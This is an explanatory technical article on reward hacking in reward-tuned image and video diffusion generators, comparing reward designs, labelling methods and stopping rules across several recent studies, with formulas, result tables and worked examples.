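| Qwen, fixed | 77.32 | 59.16 | 66.34 | 75.00 | 79.72 |
| Qwen, TaRoS | 74.21 | 63.49 | 72.00 | 76.00 | 80.56 |

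Tuning on VideoAlign with fixed weights made single objects easier to recognise but lowered the score for spatial relationships by more than 5 points. In the mug example, the generator might draw a better mug and book but put the mug on the correct side less often. The total score barely changed, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed the drop in the spatial score. The score for actions fell by only one point, which is much weaker evidence of harm.

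TaRoS almost removed the spatial loss with VideoAlign and produced a gain with Qwen. Its user study doesn't show how much of that came from the changing weights, because raters did not compare TaRoS with fixed weights. The 65 raters each compared 20 pairs of videos, and for text alignment they favoured TaRoS in 53% of responses and the original generator in 17%.

### How TaRoS changes the weights

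As tuning continues, the scores within a group get closer together, and GRPO magnifies the small differences between them, as it does with images. TaRoS also tries to deal with this problem.

For each component $j$ of the reward, such as visual quality or text alignment, TaRoS measures how unequal the scores $r_j$ are within a group of $G$ clips:

$$S_j=\frac{\sqrt G-\lVert r_j\rVert_1/\lVert r_j\rVert_2}{\sqrt G-1}.$$

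Here $\lVert r_j\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute scores and $\lVert r_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. $S_j$ is 0 when all the scores are equal and 1 when only one differs from zero. TaRoS then calculates a utility and a weight for each component:

$$g_j=h(\bar r_j-\tau_j)+\beta(S_j-S_{j+1}),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}.$$

Here $h$ is a smooth increasing function, such as a sigmoid, and $\tau_j$ is a threshold for the average score $\bar r_j$. Li and colleagues fix the order of the components and put visual quality first, arguing that viewers can judge motion and content reliably only when the picture is clear. For the last component, $S_{j+1}$ is 0. The reward for a clip is the weighted sum of its component scores.

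Suppose four dog clips score 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 for visual quality, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 for text alignment. $S$ is almost 0 for visual quality and 0.11 for text alignment. With a plain sigmoid, thresholds of 0.75 and $\beta=0.3$, visual quality still gets 51% of the weight and text alignment 49%, because visual quality's high average outweighs its small spread.

In this example, text alignment would decide the ranking with either these weights or equal weights. A steeper $h$ or a larger $\beta$ would change the weights more. $S$ also depends on where a scale starts. Adding 5 to each text-alignment score leaves GRPO's advantages the same but cuts $S$ from 0.11 to less than 0.001. The benefit of TaRoS may therefore depend on how a developer scales the component scores.

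Li and colleagues chose Qwen partly because its scores varied little across topics in 2,000 real videos. The coefficient of variation of its scores (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 3.4%, compared with 55.8% for VideoAlign. But a bias towards certain topics matters less in GRPO than it seems, because all the clips in a group share a prompt.

Low variation can also mean that a judge gives almost everything the same mark. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate 240 videos from 1 to 5. Its average rating was 4.75, and it gave the two videos different ratings in only 58 of 240 pairs. *EmoReward* (2026), a paper on emotion in generated video, points out that the coefficient of variation measures spread, not the quality of a training signal. It also checks how well rewards rank clips for the same prompt.

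### Visual quality as the only target

Tang and colleagues directly tested what happens when the reward leaves out alignment. They tuned Wan-2.2-A14B, a larger video generator, with GRPO on visual quality alone, using VideoReward's visual-quality output in one run and their own scorer, RewardVerse, in the other.

| VBench measure | Original | Tuned on VideoReward | Tuned on RewardVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
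| Imaging quality | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.653 |
| Average of three text measures | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Human action | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.950 |
| Subject consistency | 0.898 | 0.881 | 0.894 |

Tuning with VideoReward slightly improved imaging quality but lowered the prompt-alignment scores. VideoReward computes visual quality without using the prompt, so this reward did not penalize the generator for ignoring the prompt. A developer who checked only imaging quality would have judged the run a success.

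Before it receives the video, RewardVerse writes five criteria based on the prompt and the quality being judged. It then scores the video on each criterion and takes a weighted average. The scorer receives the prompt even when judging visual quality, which may explain why alignment held up better. The written criteria could also have helped, but this comparison can't separate the two effects.

VBench is independent of both rewards, but the clips had only 17 frames, about a second at 16 frames a second. That is too short to test whether a dog drops a ball and then sits down. The human-action scores are all multiples of 0.05, so they may come from as few as 20 clips, in which case the fall from 0.900 to 0.800 would be a difference of two clips. No people rated the tuned generators' videos.

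### When the preferred clip moves less

A preference for low-motion videos can come from the pairs used for training. In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a strong negative correlation between motion and visual quality. They present this as a conflict within human preferences but later describe it as a correlation among their reward model's scores, so it's unclear how much of the conflict comes from people and how much from the model.

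The McDPO paper studied the effect with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of videos without calculating a reward during tuning. DPO makes the generator fit the preferred clip better than before and the rejected clip worse. On the generator VideoCrafter2, an existing DPO method, VideoDPO, lowered VBench's dynamic degree score from 42.50 to 32.64, while the paper's own version, McDPO, raised it to 43.26. Su and colleagues also trained on VideoDPO's pairs, so a bias in those pairs may have contributed to the loss of motion they saw with a frozen reward model.

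McDPO adjusts each pair according to how much the two clips move. If $\Delta$ is the preferred clip's object and camera motion minus the rejected clip's, as rated by the reward model, the weights on the two clips are

$$w_{\text{preferred}}=0.5+\sigma(\Delta),\qquad w_{\text{rejected}}=2-w_{\text{preferred}}.$$

When the two clips have equal motion, both weights are 1. If the preferred clip moves less and $\Delta=-2$, its weight falls to 0.62, so the generator learns less from its stillness. But the rejected clip's weight rises to 1.38, which pushes the generator harder away from the clip with more motion. This second change works against the correction's purpose, so it isn't obvious from the formula that motion should increase.

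The comparison with VideoDPO doesn't isolate the effect of the motion correction, because the two methods also used different preference labels. Correcting for object motion alone gave a dynamic degree of 40.57, and correcting for camera motion alone gave 38.65, so correcting for both appears to help. A run with the new labels and no correction would show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

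VBench's motion measure is separate from the reward model that chose the pairs, and Yang and colleagues also had people judge 100 groups of generated videos. The raters preferred the team's generator to the VideoDPO-tuned one on instruction following, motion, visual quality and overall. This evidence supports the complete method, including its labels, more than it supports the weighting formula.

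## Choosing rewards and deciding when to stop a tuning run

A tuning run often reaches its highest reward at the end but makes its best pictures some time earlier. To find that earlier point, a developer needs other measures to compare with the reward, and should choose them before training, when no result can influence the choice. The steps, in order, are:

1. State the goal as a question that people can answer, such as "Is the mug on the side that the prompt names?" A developer who mainly wants pictures that people like needs a different question and probably a different reward.
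2. Choose a reward that passed the fixed-image test or, for video, the order test, on the generator's own outputs.
3. Choose held-out scorers from a different family, with a different base model and different training data. Add a measure of something the reward ignores, such as motion in clips or variety among pictures for the same prompt.
4. Fix the human check: the prompts (none of them from training), the question, the rule for ties and the number of comparisons.
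5. Write down a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the reward.
6. Save checkpoints often. When Su and colleagues tuned a video generator on a frozen reward, the share of moving clips fell by a fifth in the first 500 updates and by half in the next 500, so a checkpoint every 500 updates would have been too few.

### KL penalties

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a KL penalty mainly delays reward hacking. Runs with the penalty gained reward more slowly, but at similar rewards their pictures had similar faults to those from runs without it. Preference-trained rewards led to recurring styles and colours, and GenEval led to bare or missing backgrounds. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit from the penalty at equal reward.

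In theory, the penalty should at least prevent changes that don't raise the reward, because at the exact maximum of the penalised objective, no other generator with the same average reward is closer to the original. But a generator can stay close to the original without following the prompt. Suppose half of the original pictures have warm light and a tenth have the mug on the correct side. If a share $p$ of the original pictures has some feature, giving it to every picture requires a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$, which is 0.69 for warm light and 2.30 for the mug. If the scorer gives the same bonus for each, correcting the mug raises the average reward 1.8 times as much but requires 3.3 times as much divergence, so the penalty favours warm light.

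A penalty is still useful because a slower run gives the developer more checkpoints to choose from before the damage sets in.

### Mixed rewards and checklists

Adding a second reward can counteract the first one's faults. Liang and colleagues' generator drew the right objects on empty backgrounds when trained on GenEval alone, and richer scenes when they added HPS. The second reward delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping.

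Mixing rewards also slows progress on each one. With Liang and colleagues' method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.976 on GenEval when tuned on that reward alone and 0.924 when CLIP and HPSv2.1 were also rewards. With GRPO, the scores were 0.962 and 0.771. The lower scores in the mixed runs may be partly due to the training prompts, since only a third of them were GenEval prompts.

Rewards that are combined need to have different faults. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned two generators on preference-trained scorers, singly and together, and on a checklist combined with PickScore. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the results on 1,000 new prompts, and people cast 1,899 votes on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table gives the results as percentages.

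| Reward | Judge prefers it to the original, SD 3.5 Medium | Judge prefers it to the original, FLUX.1-dev | People prefer checklist and PickScore to it, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | – | 55.9 |
| PickScore | 52.2 | 60.8 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 32.9 | 50.7 | 63.0 |
| ImageReward | 32.8 | – | 95.5 |
| PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward | 38.2 | 51.0 | 70.2 |

Tuning Stable Diffusion on four combined preference scorers made it worse than the original model, probably because the scorers all give higher scores to certain looks. The checklist and PickScore did better, but their lead over the original model in human votes is modest. With 300 votes, the standard error of that lead would be about 2.9 points.

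The checklist works like DSG. Gemini 3 Pro turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions before training, and Qwen3.5-27B answers them for each picture. If $\mathrm{Pa}(q)$ is the set of questions that question $q$ depends on, the reward is

$$s(x,c)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}y_q,\qquad y_q=\mathbb{1}[\text{judge answers yes to }q]\prod_{p\in\mathrm{Pa}(q)}y_p.$$

For the mug prompt, an image with no book fails three of the five questions, while one with the mug on the wrong side fails only one. The reward therefore penalizes missing objects most heavily. A generator tuned without the dependency rule won only 45.8% of comparisons with the full version. Replacing the prompt-specific questions with 15 general ones lowered performance by 3.4 points. Qwen's answers matched a human annotator's on 91.9% of 1,810 questions, so the reward is fairly accurate on individual elements.

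Tuning on HPSv3 alone raised the HPSv3 score by 33% and lowered the checklist score by about 14%. On FLUX.1-dev, tuning on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%, while tuning on both raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. It's surprising that adding PickScore helped the checklist score, but clearer pictures may be easier for the judge to check.

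Rewards on different scales need care, because a plain sum follows whichever varies most. Ban and colleagues therefore normalise each reward within its group before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

Suppose four mug pictures have checklist scores of 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, and preference scores of 5, 9, 4 and 8. The plain sum is highest for the second picture, which has the mug on the wrong side. If each set of scores is normalised before adding, the totals are -1.73, 0.21, -0.21 and 1.73. The fourth picture then ranks first, and it has the right layout and the second-highest preference score. In practice, the normalised version beat a plain weighted sum in only 51.3% of comparisons, which is within the noise. The choice of rewards seems to have mattered much more than how they were added.

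A developer can also add a reward that targets one known fault. ArtifactReward targets malformed objects, and LongCat-Video's motion reward targets static clips.

### A separate target for each prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that mixed rewards fail partly because some prompts can reach much higher scores than others. Ordinary gradient tuning minimises a constant minus the weighted rewards, which the paper describes as giving every prompt the same ceiling. A more likely problem is that this loss keeps pushing for a higher score however good the picture already is. The constant itself can't cause hacking, because it drops out of the gradient.

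Their method first generates 50 pictures per prompt and keeps the scores of those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other picture scores at least as high on every reward and higher on one. Tuning then moves the scores of worse pictures towards that front, using optimal transport to match them to targets. Similarly, CoRe stops trying to raise a generated video clip's score once it is as high as a real clip's.

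To detect hacking, Ba and colleagues measure the share of pictures that beat the original generator's on every scorer (the joint domination rate) and the share that lose on every scorer (the joint collapse rate). An average can hide these losses because large gains for some pictures offset them. The results below are percentages for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. In Ba and colleagues' tests, ICT and HP predicted human choices best, at about 88%, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP.

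| Reward | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four scorers | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| HPS | 20.8 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| HP | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| All four, weighted 2:3:2:3 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Pareto method | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

If the four scores moved independently and at random, the three columns would be 25, 6.25 and 6.25. The Pareto method does clearly better, but fewer than one in five pictures improved on all four scores. The first column is also weak evidence, because the method finishes its training on ICT and HP. The tuned picture had the higher CLIP score for only 43.6% of prompts, so the gain may not be in alignment.

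People judging both fidelity and appeal preferred the Pareto method's pictures to the original model's 76.3% of the time, and to those from tuning on HP alone 61.3% of the time. The study used 300 prompts, but every win rate it reports is a multiple of 1/93, which suggests that each comparison rests on about 93 judgements. If so, the lead over tuning on HP alone is only about two standard errors.

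### Scoring against wrong prompts

TextNorm, a method from 2024, uses wrong prompts to correct an existing scorer without retraining it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, had a language model write prompts $c_1,\dots,c_m$ that resemble the original prompt $c_0$ but mean something different. The new reward is

$$r_{\text{norm}}(x,c_0)=\frac{\exp(r(x,c_0)/\tau)}{\exp(r(x,c_0)/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(r(x,c_j)/\tau)},$$

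where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the reward reacts to differences.

The invented scorer described earlier gave a plain, correct picture 5.0 for "mug to the left" and 4.6 for "mug to the right", and gave an attractive, wrong picture 6.8 and 7.0. The ordinary score therefore ranks the wrong picture higher. Normalising with $\tau=1$ and one wrong prompt gives rewards of 0.60 for the correct picture and 0.45 for the wrong one, which puts the correct picture first. As in the fixed-image test, any part of the score that depends only on the picture cancels.

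TextNorm can only use differences that the scorer already detects. PickScore and ImageReward, the scorers that Kim and colleagues used, performed at chance when Su and colleagues tested them on positions, so comparing scores for "left" and "right" would mostly add noise. Training a scorer on CrossPairs, by contrast, can teach it to tell the two apart.

Kim and colleagues measured how often a picture that people called correct outscored one that they called incorrect. For PickScore alone, the figure was 76.4%. Normalising it over wrong prompts from a language model raised this to 78.0%, and combining it with a normalised ImageReward raised it to 82.2%, so most of the improvement came from adding the second scorer. When the wrong prompts were chosen at random, the figure fell to 64.1%, which is worse than PickScore without normalisation.

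Three human annotators judged 60 sets of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. When the generator learned from pictures with high rewards, TextNorm won about twice as often on alignment as the scorers it was built from, with similar image quality. Reinforcement learning improved alignment more but made the pictures look worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because the labels used to adjust TextNorm mostly reflected alignment. TextNorm's formula may also contribute, because it removes the part of the score that would have rewarded good looks. TextNorm therefore probably needs a separate quality reward in any long tuning run.

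### Better labels for the reward

Noisy labels can also make a reward easier to exploit. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark single videos as pass or fail on one criterion instead of choosing between two videos. Five annotators agreed 77% of the time on the pass-or-fail task and 55% on the comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha was also higher for the pass-or-fail labels, at 0.49 compared with 0.35, but that is still only moderate consistency.

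To train a scorer, they pair passing videos with failing ones, even when the prompts differ. They also pair passing videos with each other as ties. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. This discourages the scorer from giving a few good videos very high scores because of a feature such as warm light. GRPO would cancel out a uniform shrinking of the scores, so any benefit in tuning must come from having fewer outliers. Pairwise rewards also limit outliers, but they do so by using win rates during tuning.

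Lian and colleagues tuned the open video generator HunyuanVideo with several versions of the scorer, all trained to judge physical plausibility and deformed bodies. The human fidelity scores in the table come from VBench-2.0, the successor to VBench.

| Training loss for the scorer | Scorer's accuracy | Human fidelity after tuning | VideoReward motion quality after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | 0.843 | -0.098 |
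| Bradley-Terry | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Bradley-Terry with ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| The same, plus a pass-or-fail classification loss | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

The last two scorers were equally accurate, but tuning with one of them gave better results on both measures, so preference accuracy alone is not enough to choose a reward. The motion-quality column is weaker evidence than the fidelity column because VideoReward's motion output can score frozen clips above moving ones.

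These results don't show that the method improves alignment. Lian and colleagues also trained an alignment scorer, which reached 79% accuracy on test videos like those in its training data but only 60% on videos from other generators. Tuning also makes a generator's videos less like the scorer's training data, so the scorer may become less accurate as tuning proceeds.

### Rewards without preference labels

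*PISCES* (Le, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), one of two recent video methods that need no preference labels, builds two rewards on InternVideo2, a model trained on videos and text. The first reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the generated clip, after a learned map moves the prompt's embedding closer to those of real videos. The second is InternVideo2's estimate of whether the clip matches the prompt, after a correction that links each word to relevant parts of the clip.

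That correction penalises links between a word and frames far from the moment where the model's attention for that word is centred. It can tie "drops" to one moment and "sits" to another, but it doesn't require the drop to come first. Any sensitivity to order would have to come from InternVideo2, so a developer should run the order test on the complete reward.

PISCES, by Le and colleagues, raised HunyuanVideo's semantic score on VBench from 75.82 to 80.33. In a study with 85 participants and 400 prompts, people preferred its videos to those of the original and two other tuned versions in 57% to 69% of comparisons, across alignment, visual quality and motion. This is good evidence of a real improvement. On a second generator, VideoCrafter2, the semantic score rose from 73.42 to 75.82 with the uncorrected InternVideo2 rewards and to 77.63 with the corrections, so the uncorrected rewards account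 for more than half of the gain. PISCES also keeps a loss that ties the generator to real video data, which may have helped to prevent reward hacking.

*Diffusion-DRF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the reward. The model answers questions about alignment, physics and visual quality, and explains each answer. Gradients pass from those answers back to the generator. For physics and visual quality, the model also receives, as a reference, a real video with the same caption.

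Tuning Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B with PickScore as the reward soon lowered its overall VBench-2.0 score well below the original generator's. With VideoReward, or with a single yes-or-no question to the frozen model, the score rose at first and then declined. Only the full set of questions kept it above the original throughout. The best PickScore checkpoint scored 49.62, against 52.99 for the original generator, so stopping that run early could not have improved on the original. The best checkpoint with the full set of questions scored 55.38.

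Alignment questions alone gave a score of 52.15, slightly below the original, mostly because creativity and human fidelity fell. Adding questions about visual quality and physics produced the full gain. The value of the explanations is harder to judge because the published results list exactly the same six scores for the version without explanations and a version without the visual-quality questions, which suggests a copying error.

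People compared 200 pairs of videos for alignment. They preferred the tuned generator in 29% of pairs and the original in 17%, and called the other 54% ties. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but for most prompts people noticed no improvement.

### A second judge and a count of habits

A generator can pick up habits that no prompt asked for, and an alignment score may not reveal them. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* studies this in a generator that learns from a critic, a vision-language model that finds mistakes in the picture and rewrites the prompt. When a picture for "four brown monkeys" showed three, the critic's rewrite corrected the count but also added a mossy log and golden sunset light. Training on whole rewrites like this barely improved alignment but taught the generator the critic's additions.

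The method it proposes, Hindsight Twins, fills in the same rewrite twice, once with the correction ("four") and once with the mistake ("three"). If $v(p)$ is the prediction that a copy of the generator makes from prompt $p$ at one denoising step, the training target is

$$v(\text{user's prompt})+\lambda w\,\big[v(\text{rewrite with correction})-v(\text{rewrite with mistake})\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and $w$ gives it more weight at noisier steps, which determine the layout. The log and the sunset appear in both rewrites, so their effects largely cancel.

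To test this, the researchers told the critic to add sunset light, cold light or a vintage film look to every rewrite. They then counted how often each one appeared in the generator's pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sunsets rose from 2.2% of pictures to over 80% with two earlier methods, but stayed below 4% with Hindsight Twins. The main alignment score rose by 11.1 points on held-out prompts.

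The critic and the main judge both came from the Qwen3-VL family. The study's second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, also counted the habits, and its counts correlated at 0.98 with another rater's. A second judge doesn't replace the habit count, because two judges that check only for four brown monkeys will both accept output that also contains a sunset.

The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the habits. A developer usually doesn't know, but can show a vision-language model a set of pictures from the tuned generator and ask what they have in common that the prompts don't mention. The developer can then run the original and tuned generators on new prompts and count how often those features appear in each set of pictures. Unrequested people and garbled text are worth counting from the start, because tuning on other rewards has produced both.

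### When to stop

Kim and colleagues based their stopping rule only on the reward used for tuning. They kept the earliest checkpoint at which the largest number of pictures outscored the original generator's. Such a rule works if the reward is accurate, but it can select a badly hacked checkpoint if tuning has begun to exploit the reward.

Ba and colleagues automate a check that doesn't use the reward. At fixed intervals, GPT-4o inspects new pictures for early signs of the damage that each scorer tends to cause. If it finds any, their method drops the responsible scorer and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the checks added 0.4% overhead to training. But because GPT-4o looks for visible damage, it would probably miss a prompt error such as a well-drawn mug on the wrong side.

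The next table uses invented numbers to show how a developer might monitor a video tuning run. The goal is better alignment on prompts like the one about the dog and the ball, and the reward combines a checklist with a preference-trained scorer. Of the two held-out scorers, one answers questions about alignment using a different model family, and the other is a preference-trained scorer with a different base model. At each checkpoint, people judge alignment in 400 pairs of clips, each with one clip from the tuned generator and one from the original. Ties count as half a win.

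| Updates | Reward | Held-out alignment scorer | Held-out preference scorer | Clips that move | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 5.0 | 70% | – |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 5.2 | 69% | 54% |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 5.4 | 67% | 59% |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 5.7 | 63% | 60% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 6.0 | 48% | 55% |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 6.2 | 30% | 46% |

The developer decided in advance to stop if the alignment score fell at two checkpoints in a row, or if fewer than 60% of clips showed movement when the prompt called for it. The second condition would end the run at update 400. The last row shows what would have happened if the run had continued.

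The developer should keep the checkpoint from update 200. The human win rate at update 300 is 1 point higher, but each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The earlier checkpoint has also lost less motion. The reward and the held-out preference score are both highest at update 500, whose outputs people liked less than the original model's. Before releasing the chosen checkpoint, the developer should repeat the human comparison on new prompts, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

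Having people judge every checkpoint takes 2,000 comparisons in this example. Running the automatic measures throughout and having people judge only the two or three checkpoints that pass the rule would take far fewer.

If every automatic score rises but the human win rate stays near 50%, the human check may be too small. If the true win rate were 55%, 400 comparisons without ties would have only about an even chance of detecting the improvement, and an 80% chance would take about 780. The prompts may also be so easy that both generators satisfy them and most comparisons are ties. If a larger check on harder prompts still finds no gain, the scorers probably share a bias.

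To look for that bias, the developer can score the original and tuned clips again with a wrong prompt, such as "a dog sits down and then drops a ball". Suppose tuning raised the score by 0.30 with the correct prompt and by 0.27 with the wrong one. Only 0.03 of the rise then depends on what the prompt asks for. The developer should keep the original generator and change the reward, because more training on the same reward would mostly raise the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt.
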